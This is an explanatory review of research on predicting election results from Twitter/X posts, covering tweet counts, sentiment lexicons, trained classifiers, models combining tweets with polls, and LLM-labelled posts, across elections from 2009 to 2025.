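Tumasjan's team counted only the parties already in parliament. A forecaster could apply that rule before an election, but it would give every newcomer zero. Jungherr and colleagues anticipated the defence that everybody knew the Pirates had no chance, and pointed out that people knew this largely from polls. A forecaster who drops a party for that reason is already using polls, so the tweets are no longer an independent forecast.

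The Pirates' lead probably came from the kind of people who used Twitter. Jungherr gave the same explanation in a talk, according to Snurb's (2013) blog report, *What Do Twitter Patterns around Elections Actually Tell Us?*

Jungherr and colleagues then went back to the six original parties and changed the dates:

| Tweets counted, 2009 | MAE (points) |
|---|---|
| 13 August to 19 September (original dates) | 1.51 |
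| 13 August to 27 September (election day) | 2.13 |
| 20 August to 19 September | 1.62 |
| 27 August to 19 September | 1.82 |
| 3 to 19 September | 1.90 |
| 10 to 19 September | 2.17 |
| 17 to 19 September | 3.34 |

The original dates gave the smallest error of the seven. That doesn't mean Tumasjan's team went looking for them, but the paper gives no reason for starting on a Thursday in mid-August and stopping on a Saturday eight days before the vote. Including tweets from those last eight days made the forecast worse, which is odd because polls usually become more accurate as an election approaches.

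Tumasjan's team published a reply, *Where there is a sea there are pirates* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2012). In the longer version of their original study, they had written that Twitter "may complement traditional methods of political forecasting". The 2009 data do not support this claim or the team's stronger one, that Twitter is a valid indicator of political opinion. To complement the polls, tweets would have to improve a forecast that already included the polls. The study only compared the two, and most of the polls were closer to the result.

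### Six Senate races in 2010

In *How (Not) To Predict Elections*, the computer scientists Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello tried the published methods on six other elections, all US Senate races from 2010. They had 234,697 tweets for the January special election in Massachusetts, but only 13,019 in total for five close races in November, randomly sampled from the week before the vote.

They made two forecasts for each race. One was the tweet count, as in Germany, except that they dropped tweets naming both candidates. The other used the lexicon from O'Connor and colleagues' 2010 study to sort tweets into positive, negative and neutral. A positive tweet about a candidate counted as support for that candidate, a negative one counted as support for the opponent, and neutral tweets did not count. Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011), in *Limits of Electoral Predictions Using Twitter*,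 a shorter paper on the same work, list the forecasts for every race. The errors below are in points of the two-party vote:

| Race | Tweet count: error | Winner | Sentiment: error | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 6.3 | wrong | 1.1 | right |
| Colorado | 24.6 | wrong | 12.4 | right |
| Nevada | 1.9 | right | 4.7 | wrong |
| California | 3.8 | right | 6.3 | wrong |
| Kentucky | 39.6 | right | 1.2 | right |
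| Delaware | 26.5 | wrong | 19.8 | wrong |
| **Average** | **17.1** | **3 of 6** | **7.6** | **3 of 6** |

Each method picked three of the six winners, as many as random guessing would on average. Sitting senators ran in Nevada, California and Colorado, and all three won. Always picking the incumbent would have been right in those races, but each Twitter method got at least one of them wrong.

Six races is a small sample, though, and a method that picks the winner 80 percent of the time would still get three or fewer of six right about one time in ten. The size of the errors is better evidence. The three researchers put the usual error of professional polls at 2 to 3 points, while the tweet count missed by more than 20 points in half the races. In Kentucky it correctly picked Rand Paul but gave him 95 percent, and he won 56. In Delaware the Republican Christine O'Donnell had 68 percent of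 the tweets and 41 percent of the vote. She had drawn national attention that autumn with a television advertisement denying she was a witch, and a tweet count can't distinguish that kind of attention from support.

In Massachusetts, the predicted winner depended on which dates were counted. In the six days before the election, the Democrat, Martha Coakley, led with 53.9 percent of the tweets. The team kept collecting until the day after the vote, and over the whole period the Republican, Scott Brown, had 53.3 percent, less than a point above the 52.4 percent of the two-party vote he won. But that figure includes ten hours of tweets from after the result, when people were talking about the surprise winner.

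The sentiment forecast for Massachusetts, based on tweets from before the vote, was only 1.1 points off. To check the program that scored the tweets, the researchers read 2,259 tweets by people who gave their location as Massachusetts and appeared in the collection only once, and labelled each as supporting or opposing one of the candidates, or as neutral. The program was right about 37 percent of the time on average across these five groups, compared with 33 percent for random guessing between positive, negative and neutral. It scored more of the tweets opposing Brown as positive (124) than as negative (76).

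The program labelled tweets poorly but still came within 1.1 points of the result. The labels suggest that the people tweeting favoured Coakley more than the voters did, and that the program's mistakes happened to cancel this out. If every tweet that the readers did not judge neutral named the candidate it supported or opposed, 53.6 percent of these tweets favoured Coakley by the readers' labels and 47.4 percent by the program's. Her actual two-party share was 47.6 percent, so more accurate labels would have produced a worse forecast and the wrong winner.

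The program also handled propaganda badly. The collection included 925 tweets from a "Twitter bomb", an organised burst of misleading messages about Coakley. The program scored 344 of them as negative and 369 as positive, so the smear campaign slightly helped her in the forecast. Chung and Mustafaraj (2011), in *Can Collective Sentiment Expressed on Twitter Predict Political Elections?*, applied the same kinds of methods to another set of election tweets and also judged the methods inadequate.

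### Why the errors don't cancel out

O'Connor and colleagues' argument that misread tweets cancel out is weaker when the aim is to predict a vote share rather than a trend. The mistakes then distort the predicted share, unless they favour each candidate equally often.

Gayo-Avello (2011), in *Don't Turn Social Media Into Another 'Literary Digest' Poll*, tested whether tweets alone could predict the 2008 US presidential election. (The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, ran an enormous straw poll that picked the wrong president in 1936.) The tweets named the candidates, were posted between 1 June and 3 November 2008, and came from known counties, so he could make a forecast for each state studied. Forecasts based on sentiment missed by 13.10 points on average, and those based on tweet counts missed by 15.87. Both methods greatly overestimated support for Barack Obama and predicted that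 he would win Texas, which he lost.

Twitter's users were younger than the electorate, so Gayo-Avello tried to adjust for age. Matching names and counties against public records gave the ages of about 2,500 users, most of them between 18 and 44. Weighting each age group by its 2004 turnout cut the error to 11.61 points, but most of it remained.

Gayo-Avello also checked the program's guesses about individual users against their declared votes. On election day, a website called TwitVote had asked people to tweet their votes with the hashtag #twitvote. *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data* (Gayo-Avello, 2013) reports that 88.8 percent of the users the program classed as Obama supporters said they had voted for Obama, but only 17.7 percent of those it classed as John McCain supporters said they had voted for McCain.

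Much of the gap between the program's results for Obama and McCain comes from the mix of users, not from a program that does better on Democrats than Republicans. About 86 percent of the people who declared a vote had chosen Obama, so labelling users at random would have been right about 86 percent of the time for Obama and 14 percent for McCain. The program did only a little better. Labelling users by the candidate they mentioned most often did worse than random guessing, and far worse for McCain.

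Some round numbers show what this does to a forecast. Take 1,000 users, of whom 850 support Obama and 150 support McCain, and a program that is right about 60 percent of each group:

| | Classed as Obama | Classed as McCain |
|---|---|---|
| 850 Obama supporters | 510 | 340 |
| 150 McCain supporters | 60 | 90 |
| **Total** | **570** | **430** |

The program is right about 89 percent of the users it gives to Obama and 21 percent of those it gives to McCain, close to Gayo-Avello's figures. It treats the two groups equally, with a 40 percent error rate for each. But 340 mistakes go one way and 60 go the other, and Obama's share comes out at 57 percent instead of 85. In general, if the true share is *p* and the program misreads a fraction *a* of that candidate's supporters and a fraction *b* of the opponent's, the measured share is

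*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

The mistakes cancel only when *pa* equals (1 − *p*)*b*. If the error rates are equal, this happens only in an exactly tied race. The formula does not include the number of users, so collecting a million of them would still give 57 percent, only more precisely.

These mistakes probably made the 2008 forecast more accurate. If the users in Gayo-Avello's collection voted like those who declared their votes, a program that made no mistakes would have predicted about 86 percent for Obama, who won 53 percent nationally. As in Massachusetts, misread tweets offset part of the bias in who was tweeting. So a small error in one election is poor evidence that a method reads opinions well, and improving the program can make the forecast worse.

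### Trained classifiers in France

In *Every tweet counts?* (2012), Ceron, Curini and colleagues dealt with the misreading of tweets directly by using a method that the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Gary King had published in 2010. People first read a sample of the tweets and label the opinion in each. A program then estimates what share of all the tweets expresses each opinion, without deciding what any single tweet means.

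It does this by comparing word patterns. Suppose the word "change" appears in 40 percent of the tweets that the readers labelled as supporting François Hollande and in 10 percent of those supporting Nicolas Sarkozy. If it appears in 25 percent of all the tweets, and *h* is Hollande's share of them, then

0.40*h* + 0.10(1 − *h*) = 0.25

and *h* is 50 percent. A program that gave Hollande every tweet containing "change" and Sarkozy all the others would have arrived at 25 percent. The real method does the same sum for many combinations of words at once. In the notation of the paper, P(S) = P(S|D) × P(D), where S is the pattern of words and D the opinion. The computer counts P(S), the readers' labels supply P(S|D), and the program solves for P(D).

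The labelled tweets need not contain the right proportion of Hollande supporters, but they must use words in the same way as other tweets by people with the same opinion. If Hollande's supporters start using new slogans in the last week and nobody labels new tweets, the estimate drifts.

Ceron and colleagues applied this method to both French elections of 2012. Using tweets from the nine days before the presidential runoff on 6 May, they picked the right winner, with an MAE of 3.26 points by Gayo-Avello's calculation. For the first round of the legislative elections on 10 June, using tweets from the last week, the MAE was 2.38 points. Those errors were larger than the polls' but smaller than the 4.7 points from copying the previous result, and far smaller than those of the lexicon methods in the United States.

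The presidential forecast nevertheless came close to failing. It correctly picked Hollande, who won 51.6 percent of the vote, but its error of 3.26 points implies that it gave him about 54.9 percent. The same error in the other direction would have wrongly predicted a win for Sarkozy.

The method also estimates only the opinions of people who tweet, and inferring voters' opinions from theirs is as uncertain as before. Ceron and colleagues argued that active users may influence everybody else, in which case their opinions would predict the public's later ones. Their own work on Italy suggests some caution. They used the method to measure the popularity of seven party leaders during 2011, and the leaders' ratings were on average more than 5 points lower on Twitter than in surveys, though two of the seven were more popular on Twitter. Because the gap varies from leader to leader, it is not easy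 to correct. In the method's favour, the Italian comparison gave similar results with a week or a month of tweets before each survey, which is the kind of check that the German forecast failed.

### New Jersey, 2025

These elections all took place before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and changed how it worked. *X versus reality* (Benton, Luo and Choi) repeated the simplest version of the design on X for the New Jersey governor's race of November 2025. Several polls showed Democrat Mikie Sherrill and Republican Jack Ciattarelli tied. Between 22 and 29 October, the team found 108,640 posts naming Sherrill and 230,277 naming Ciattarelli. On election day, 4 November, Ciattarelli had almost five times as many posts as Sherrill, but she won by nearly 14 points.

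Sherrill had 32 percent of the October posts and about 57 percent of the two-candidate vote. Benton and colleagues call the gap nearly 40 percent, but measured like the other errors here, it is about 25 points per candidate, or 50 points on the margin. This error is about as large as the tweet count's errors in Colorado and Delaware in 2010, even though this sample was many times larger.

The sentiment of the posts also pointed to the wrong winner. Benton and colleagues measured sentiment only for election day, using Tweet Binder, a commercial program that labels posts as positive or negative. It found thirty times as many positive posts about Ciattarelli as negative ones, and scored the posts about Sherrill as 15.5 percent more negative than those about Ciattarelli. The thirty-to-one ratio is hard to believe for a bitter two-party race. The program measures tone, not stance, so a cheerful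 reminder to vote is positive whoever posts it. The study also includes no check of the program's labels against human readers. The sentiment result is therefore much weaker evidence than the post counts.

Benton and colleagues counted posts rather than people, so a thousand posts could come from a thousand supporters or from a few very busy accounts. Anyone in the world could write them, and the race had national attention. The paper mentions foreign accounts, bots, supporters who post heavily to look like a majority, and a platform that may show some views more than others, but it does not test any of these possible explanations. The study shows that post counts on X can strongly favor the losing candidate, but it does not show whether counting New Jersey users by stance would have predicted the result better.

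### What a hit or a miss can show

To forecast a vote from tweets, researchers have to choose the keywords, dates and parties to include. If they already know the result when they choose, a good match shows only that some set of choices fits it, and readers can't tell how many other sets would have failed.

A single successful prediction can mislead even if nobody cheats. Suppose a worthless method has a one-in-ten chance of coming within 2 points of a result by luck. If ten teams each try it on a different election, there is a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one succeeds. Gayo-Avello points out that researchers are more likely to publish a success than a failure, so the lucky team's paper may be the only one anybody reads. Similarly, a single team that can choose among seven sets of dates, two lists of parties, and either counts or sentiment has 28 possible forecasts. These overlap,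 so they amount to fewer than 28 separate attempts, but the paper usually reports only one.

Critics can also choose which parties and days to include, so neither the 9-point error with the Pirates nor the 1.65-point error is the "true" accuracy of tweet counts, and a three-day sample would make many methods look bad. But Tumasjan and colleagues claimed that the number of tweets reflects the vote, and a claim that general has to hold under choices they didn't make. The Senate study is a fairer test than either side's German figures because its researchers used two published methods with small changes and did not design one to fit their races. The failure of those two methods is not evidence against every way of using tweets, and the French results came from a different method.

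Supporters of tweet counting could blame a 3-point error on a badly chosen week, but that wouldn't explain the failure in New Jersey, where Ciattarelli led on Twitter by two to one in late October and by almost five to one on election day.

Researchers could remove most of these doubts by publishing a forecast before the vote, along with their keywords, dates and parties. None of the studies Gayo-Avello reviewed in 2013 had done so.

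## Models that combine tweets with polls

Tsakalidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2015) used tweets and opinion polls to forecast the May 2014 European Parliament elections in Germany, the Netherlands and Greece, in *Predicting elections for multiple countries using Twitter and polls*. They released their forecast for one of the three countries before the exit polls came out, the year after Gayo-Avello's review appeared. Models that combine tweets with polls usually have much smaller errors than tweet counts, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the tweets.

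### Two ways to use the polls

Some researchers use polls as an input, alongside features taken from tweets. The simplest version is

support today = *a* + *b* × (yesterday's poll) + *c* × (today's tweet features)

Suppose the tweet feature is a candidate's share of positive tweets, in percent, and the estimates from earlier days are *a* = −5, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1. At 50 percent, the tweet term adds 5 points, which cancels the −5, so the forecast equals yesterday's poll. If a good debate raises the share to 60 percent, the forecast is 1 point higher than yesterday's poll. If *a* and *c* are 0 and *b* is 1, the equation is the persistence forecast.

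A useful *c* would be positive here, since more praise should mean more support. It would stay about the same when re-estimated on another month or another election, and it would make forecasts more accurate on days not used to estimate it. Its size matters less because it depends on the units. If the tweet share ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, the same effect would give a *c* of 10. A nonzero *c* isn't enough, because even random numbers get a nonzero coefficient in a few weeks of data.

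Other researchers fit a tweet model to polls over some period, then run it on tweets alone for days or places without polls. Bovet and colleagues used a formula of this kind to convert Clinton's share of Twitter supporters into a poll share.

In practice the two approaches overlap, because nobody knows a candidate's true support on a given day before the election. To estimate *a*, *b* and *c*, the researcher has to use today's poll in place of "support today", so polls are both the input and the target. Combined models of the 2020 US race include one from George Washington University (2020), which used negative Twitter mentions and candidates' favorability in polls, and one from *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter* (2021).

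### Forecasting from the polls alone

Tweets can only be shown to help if the forecast without them is a good one. The usual choice is ARIMA (short for "autoregressive integrated moving average"), the method that Bovet and colleagues set against their tweets. A simple version predicts the change in the polls rather than their level:

predicted change today = φ × (yesterday's change) + θ × (yesterday's forecasting error)

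If the polls rose by 1 point yesterday, 0.4 points more than the model forecast, and the constants are φ = 0.3 and θ = −0.5, then the predicted change for today is 0.3 − 0.2, or 0.1 points. The negative θ means the model treats half of yesterday's forecast error as noise that will reverse. If both constants are zero, ARIMA becomes the persistence forecast. A researcher can also add a tweet score as an extra term with its own coefficient, *c*.

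Franch (2013) combined social media data with polls to forecast the UK general election of May 2010. He fitted an ARIMA model to YouGov's daily polls, using scores for the popularity of the three main party leaders on Twitter and other social media platforms. The forecast came within about one point of the result and beat the conventional polls. This is surprising because most of the final polls overstated the Liberal Democrats by several points, and a model fitted to such polls would normally do the same. The social media scores may have corrected the error, or Franch may have been lucky, and one election is not enough to tell. Franch compared his forecast with the published polls, but not with the same ARIMA model without the social media scores.

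Many researchers also use a sliding window, re-estimating the model every day from only the most recent data. With a seven-day window, they fit the model to days 1 to 7 and forecast day 8, then fit it to days 2 to 8 and forecast day 9. Each forecast is a small out-of-sample test. A short window adapts quickly if the relationship between tweets and polls changes during the campaign, but seven days give only seven data points per party, which makes overfitting likely.

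### Taking the tweets out again

Running the same model with and without the tweet features shows whether tweets improve its predictions. The polls, the days and the algorithm stay the same, so any difference in error on new data must come from the tweets. In the equation above, this means comparing the full model with one in which *c* is fixed at zero.

A model that combines tweets with polls may beat the raw polls by smoothing them, following their trend and allocating undecided voters, even if its tweet features are useless. Comparing it with the raw polls therefore doesn't show whether the tweets improve the prediction.

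Tweets that predict worse than polls may still improve a poll forecast, but only a combined model can show this, not a comparison of the two separate forecasts. In 2016, the typical error was 0.40 points for Bovet and colleagues' Twitter model and 0.33 points for ARIMA. If the two methods' errors were unrelated, averaging their forecasts would have cut the error to about 0.26. If both methods always missed in the same direction and in proportion, the average would have been off by about 0.37, worse than ARIMA alone.

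O'Connor and colleagues found in 2010 that tweets barely improved a forecast based on past values of Gallup's index. Erik Tjong Kim Sang and Johan Bos ran a similar test for the 2011 Dutch senate election, adjusting their Twitter data to fit the polls. Gayo-Avello rated one of their forecasts, which had a mean absolute error of 1.33 points, as competitive with traditional polls. But as Tsakalidis and colleagues note, the forecast improved when Tjong Kim Sang and Bos replaced the Twitter data with uniform values, so its accuracy had come from the polls.

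### A good fit to the Irish polls

Combined models can also look good because of how researchers score them. Bermingham and Smeaton (2011), in *On Using Twitter to Monitor Political Sentiment and Predict Election Results*, studied the Irish general election of 25 February 2011. They collected 32,578 tweets about the five main parties from 8 February until election day and calculated each party's share of the tweets, of the positive tweets and of the negative tweets. A fourth measure compared the positive and negative tweets about a single party:

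log₁₀ [(positive tweets + 1) / (negative tweets + 1)]

A party with 9 positive tweets and 99 negative ones scores log₁₀(10/100), or −1. The team trained a classifier on about 7,200 examples that nine people labelled by hand. It was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for calling every tweet neutral. Only 12 percent of the examples were positive, because Ireland was in an economic crisis and most opinions about politicians were negative.

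Plain tweet counts missed the parties' vote shares by 5.58 points on average. Bermingham and Smeaton then fitted a regression on all four measures to the polls published during the campaign:

| | Average error against the polls | Average error against the election result |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet counts, no fitting | – | 5.58 |
| Regression on tweet counts only | 5.51 | – |
| Regression on all four measures | 3.67 | 5.85 |
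| Average of nine polls' errors | – | 1.61 |
| Exit poll | – | 1.08 |

The figure of 3.67 is the gap between the model and the polls used to fit it, so it does not show an improvement on 5.58. The regression predicted the votes slightly less accurately than the tweet counts did. The two authors acknowledged the overfitting. They had only 45 numbers, from nine polls of five parties, and many were nearly the same from one poll to the next. A second version, which used the latest 1,000 tweets before each poll, had an error of 4.86 points against the polls and 8.04 against the result.

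Adding sentiment reduced the error against the polls from 5.51 to 3.67, but Bermingham and Smeaton compared their model with and without sentiment only on the polls they had fitted it to. Adding measures to a regression almost always improves its fit to the data used to estimate it, even if the measures are random. No version of their model used polls as an input, so removing the tweets would have left only a constant. The polls themselves gave a better forecast, with a typical error less than a third of the regression's.

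The model's largest errors were underestimating Fianna Fáil, the governing party, and overestimating the Greens. Green supporters were probably more active on Twitter than other voters. The researchers also found that many tweets about the Greens were comments on how little support the party had, and counting tweets includes these as support.

### Three countries in 2014

Tsakalidis and colleagues compared models with and without tweets. They collected about 1.1 million tweets in the three countries between 6 April and two days before each vote. For each party and day, they calculated eleven Twitter features, such as its share of tweets, its share of users and the percentage of tweets about it that were positive. They scored sentiment with English lexicons run through Google Translate, and accepted that this would do only slightly better than guessing because they cared about daily changes.

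Polls were the twelfth feature and also the target. There were 27 in Greece, 13 in the Netherlands and 9 in Germany. On days without a poll the team drew a straight line between the polls before and after. They then fitted three standard algorithms to the last seven days of data and averaged the three forecasts. To find out what the tweets contributed, they ran the same procedure with only the polls, and again with polls and tweet features but no sentiment. These are the MAEs against the election results, in points:

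| Forecast | Germany | Netherlands | Greece | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet count, as in Germany in 2009 | 9.13 | 2.66 | 4.29 | 5.36 |
| Average of the last week's polls | 0.69 | 2.26 | 1.77 | 1.57 |
| Model with polls only | 0.80 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 1.42 |
| Model with polls and tweets, no sentiment | 1.08 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Model with polls and all tweet features | 0.76 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.39 |
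| MetaPolls, a poll-aggregation website | 0.95 | 1.44 | 1.79 | 1.39 |

The full model beat the last week's polls by 0.18 points on average. The polls-only model beat them by 0.15, so the tweets account for 0.03 points of the improvement. MetaPolls did as well as the full model. In the Netherlands the tweets made the forecast slightly worse, and in Germany, which had only one poll in the last week, copying that poll gave the best forecast.

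The tweet count did badly in Germany because it overestimated the AfD, which had 25.8 percent of the party mentions but won 7.1 percent of the vote. Tweet counts had overestimated the Pirates in much the same way five years earlier. The combined model predicted 8.0 percent for the AfD because the polls put it at 7 percent.

Seven days is very little data for twelve features. An ordinary regression with more features than days can match every day exactly in infinitely many ways, so the forecast depends on which one the software chooses. In Germany, the regression was largely matching the line that the team had drawn between polls. They chose the one-week window without knowing the result and kept it when longer windows proved better, which makes the comparison more trustworthy. However, their published forecast also used a fourth algorithm, which they dropped from the paper because it performed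 poorly in Greece. The errors above are therefore not exactly those of the method behind the published forecast.

Tsakalidis and colleagues then repeated the test with windows of one to five weeks. Across the five windows and three countries, the full tweet features lowered the averaged model's error in 10 of 15 cases, and the model with tweets did better than the polls-only model in a significance test. But the 15 cases are far from independent, because they reuse the same three elections and the windows overlap. Even if they were independent, a fair coin comes up heads at least 10 times in 15 about 15 percent of the time. The paper's discussion of the main results says that whether the Twitter features helped "cannot be answered confidently here", but its conclusion reports a statistically significant boost. The first statement fits the evidence better. The team later applied the approach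 to the 2015 UK election, as New Statesman (2015) reported.

### American states with few polls

Tweets can help more where polls are scarce. National polls come out almost every day during a US presidential campaign, but many states have few polls, and uncompetitive states may have none. Beauchamp (2017), in *Predicting and Interpolating State‐Level Polls Using Twitter Textual Data*, therefore trained a model to predict state polls from tweets during the 2012 race between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. The data were 1,200 state polls and more than 100 million political tweets from users whose state could be identified, covering 1 September to election day.

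Beauchamp's model looked for words whose frequency rose and fell with the polls, whatever their tone, instead of using a sentiment lexicon. With thousands of words and 1,200 polls, the model was likely to overfit, so Beauchamp used regularization, which penalises a model for relying on many words or giving them large weights. A word counts only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty.

The test used a sliding window that moved forward in time, so the model predicted polls that were not in its training data. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting, Extrapolating and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter* (2014), reported that tweets predicted short-term changes in the polls more accurately than past polls could. The published article claims only that the Twitter measures track the polls and to some degree predict them.

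Of the four studies, this is the most promising on whether tweets add information. It covers many states instead of one national race, tests on later data, and uses a forecast from past polls as its baseline rather than the raw polls. However, it still compares tweets with polls, and the baseline is not quite the same model with the tweets removed. It also predicts other polls rather than the vote. If tweets can predict tomorrow's poll in Ohio, a campaign may save some money, but the forecast of the vote can be no better than the poll.

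*Want the most telling presidential polling data?* (O'Connell, 2016), a Northeastern University news article about the work, also reports that the model called 22 of 24 states correctly. But a forecaster who copied the 2008 winners would have made at most two mistakes, because only Indiana and North Carolina voted for different parties in 2008 and 2012. The model's performance around the televised debates is more interesting. It worked best then, and picked up the surge towards Romney after the first debate and then the move back. Past polls are least useful at such moments because they date from before the debate.

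### Repeating the polls' mistakes

The polls' errors carry over into any model fitted to them, as they would with Bovet and colleagues' formula, because a regression with a constant reproduces the average of its target over the days used to fit it. If the polls put a candidate 3 points too low on each of those days, the regression's estimates will also average 3 points too low over those days, however many tweets it has. The constant *a* includes the whole error, and *c* can only pick up movement around the wrong level.

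Four Dutch parties in the 2014 data show this well:

| Party | Last week's polls | Model with polls and tweets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVV (anti-immigration) | 16.3% | 16.7% | 13.7% |
| SP (socialists) | 13.0% | 13.3% | 9.8% |
| PvdA (labour) | 7.6% | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| GroenLinks (greens) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2% |

For all four parties, the model missed in the same direction as the polls and by about as much. The raw tweet count gave GroenLinks 7.9 percent, much closer to its real share, but a model fitted to polls corrects for such differences. The raw count still did not deserve more trust, since it also gave the SP 17.7 percent.

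A model fitted to polls could still beat them if tweets picked up a late swing that the polls missed. Researchers could instead fit the model to votes in past elections, which requires many elections.

In *using these 4 steps pollsters could use social media data to improve* (2016), an article on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Ceron, Curini and Iacus describe fitting two Twitter measures to RealClearPolitics polls from 19 September to 2 October 2016. The measures were the percentage of negative comments about Trump and the number of people who said they would vote for Clinton. Together, they explained 97 percent of the trend in the polls. From 3 October, the researchers used tweets alone. Their last estimate had Clinton winning the popular vote by 1.2 points, and she won it by 2.1.

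The final RealClearPolitics average had her ahead by 3.2 points, which missed the actual margin by 1.1 points, while the tweet model missed it by 0.9. That difference is too small to mean much in one election. An excellent fit over two weeks is also easy to get, because smoothed series correlate so readily. The article reports no result for a model without tweets.

The method did worse at the state level. It missed Trump's rise in Wisconsin and Iowa, and had Clinton half a point ahead in Michigan, which she narrowly lost. Ceron and his co-authors attribute this to the shortage of tweets with a location, only 2 to 5 percent of the total, and to calibrating on national polls, since daily state polls did not exist. Better state polling data might not have helped, though. The final polling average in Wisconsin had Clinton more than 6 points ahead, and she lost by less than one, so a model calibrated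 on Wisconsin polls would probably have reproduced that error.

### Posts labelled by language models

Large language models can judge stance much better than word lists can, which removes one weakness of the older studies. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, used one to read X posts from the 2020 US campaign. A journal version followed in March 2026.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo used the recent posts and profiles of users who had mentioned Trump or Biden to fill in a kind of survey form for each person, with age, sex, income, education, past vote and likely vote in 2020. One sample had 4,459 users with ten posts each, and a larger one had 30,154 users with at least five. Paid human workers labelled the smaller sample as a check.

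The humans and the language model agreed on the 2020 vote of 81 percent of the 3,537 users in their comparison, but the model agreed on only 71 of the 354 users the humans identified as likely non-voters. The model also overestimated incomes. In a sample of 1,000 people, it would have placed about 590 more than expected in the top bracket, above $100,000 a year.

Among users labeled as supporting one of the two main candidates, 69 percent supported Biden according to the human labelers and 68 percent according to the language model. His actual two-party share was 52.3 percent. Better reading of the posts could not have closed this gap of about 16 points, because both sets of labels agreed on it. Cerina and Duch closed it with a statistical model that estimates how each type of person votes and reweights the types to match the electorate.

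That model also includes each state's vote in 2012 and 2016, an economic index and the president's approval rating, so it uses polls indirectly. Cerina and Duch report that its state estimates were about as accurate as those of the polling aggregator FiveThirtyEight and of similar models fitted to expensive, high-quality surveys. Neither comparison isolates what the posts added, because only five states changed parties between 2016 and 2020, and a model that starts from the 2016 results is already close to the right result in most states. The natural comparison would be with the same model using past votes and approval but no X users.

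*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) departs further from the original idea by asking language models directly how favourably the public viewed the 2024 candidates, without scoring any posts. Neither project adds posts scored by a language model to a polling average, so neither tests whether reading posts on X more accurately would improve on the 0.03 points that tweets contributed in 2014.

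## A twenty-day test in the 2020 US presidential election

In *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter* (July 2021), Michael Caballero combined tweets with polls to test whether Twitter data could "replicate or outperform" the national polls in the race between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The model predicted the winner correctly, but it missed the two candidates' vote shares by 1.85 points on average, while the polling average missed them by 1.5. Caballero called the result inconclusive because the model had only 20 days of data. More days would have given a more reliable estimate of the model's accuracy, but they probably would not have made it beat the polls, because it was trained on them.

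### Collecting the tweets

The tweets came from a free collection on Kaggle, a data-sharing website. A volunteer started it in October 2020 and added tweets almost daily until 8 November. Baselight's *US Election 2020 Tweets* (2020), a copy of the collection with its description, lists each tweet's text, likes and retweets, and its author's follower count and location. Caballero used 884,391 tweets from 15 October to election day, 3 November, that contained one of four hashtags naming the candidates, and added 1,181 tweets by the candidates. The poll numbers were the RealClearPolitics national average.

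Twitter's free search tool returned only about a week of past tweets, so a researcher who had not started collecting in the summer could not use it to recover those tweets later. Sabuncu's *USA Nov.2020 Election 20 Mil. Tweets (with Sentiment and Party Name Labels)* covers a longer period, with 24.2 million tweets from 1 July to 11 November, already scored with VADER. Caballero chose not to use it because it lacked some of the data the method needed. It has retweet counts but no likes or follower counts. It includes tweet IDs, so in principle a researcher could have looked up the missing figures on Twitter, except for tweets that users had since deleted.

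The 20 days also came after the most eventful part of the autumn, which included the first televised debate on 29 September and Trump's stay in hospital with Covid-19 in early October. The polling average barely moved from one day to the next, so the model had very little variation to learn from.

### Weighting tweets by their audience

Caballero scored the public's tweets with VADER and multiplied the scores by likes, by retweets and by the author's follower count. Weighted by likes, a tweet scoring 0.6 with 1,000 likes counts for 600, and one scoring −0.5 with 20 likes counts for −10. This weighting is reasonable because a post that thousands of people like is probably better evidence of public opinion than one nobody saw.

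However, the weights also magnify VADER's mistakes. If 50,000 Trump supporters like the earlier example tweet, "What they are doing to Trump is horrible", its score of −0.54 becomes −27,000 against him. A few popular tweets can decide a day's score, because one tweet with 100,000 likes outweighs 10,000 similar tweets with nine likes each. Follower counts are an even rougher guide because they measure how many people might have seen a tweet, not how many agreed with it.

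A tweet's like count also depends on when it was recorded. The earliest version of the Kaggle collection that Baselight describes has 355,000 tweets from 15 to 22 October, and the volunteer then added most new tweets within a day or two. A tweet from 15 October may have had a week to gather likes, while one from 2 November may have had only hours. If so, part of the change in the weighted scores over the 20 days comes from the timing of the counts rather than the campaign.

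Caballero divided the likes and retweets on each candidate's own tweets by that candidate's number of followers. A candidate with 10 million followers and 200,000 likes gets 0.02, and so does one with 50 million followers and a million likes. Without this step, Trump would have led every day because he had several times as many followers as Biden. The three weighted sentiment scores and two engagement measures for each candidate make ten daily series.

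### Nineteen rows

Before fitting a model, Caballero tested whether the series were stationary. A series is stationary if its average and its typical ups and downs stay the same over time. This matters because drifting series correlate so easily. A standard check, the Dickey–Fuller test, fits this equation:

today's change = *a* + γ × (yesterday's level) + error

If γ is clearly negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, so the series keeps returning to its average. If γ is close to zero, the series drifts with no tendency to return. With 20 values, the two cases are hard to tell apart.

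Caballero then differenced the data once, replacing each value with its change from the day before. For example, the values 100, 130 and 125 become +30 and −5. The first day has no previous value, so 20 days became 19 rows. Eight of the ten series were now stationary. Differencing again might have made the other two stationary, but it would have removed another row.

Caballero also added the previous day's poll as an input, which gives the model the same structure as the combined equation in the last section. It used the 19 rows as follows:

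| Rows | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 12 | Training five algorithms |
| 3 | Choosing the best of the five |
| 4 | Testing the chosen algorithm |

Keeping these sets of days separate is good practice, because an algorithm that fits the training days best may have overfitted them, and choosing the one that does best on the test days would make the test too easy. But three days are very few for choosing among five algorithms, and a model with ten tweet series and a poll as inputs has almost as many inputs as training rows.

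### The result

The model's error was 1.85 points, 0.4 more than the polling average's (1.45 before rounding) and almost the same as the 1.9 points from copying the 2016 result. Because this was a close two-candidate race, predicting a 50–50 tie, which takes no information, would have been off by 2.25 points, less than a point worse than the polls. Picking the winner is even weaker evidence of skill than a small error, because every major polling average had Biden well ahead.

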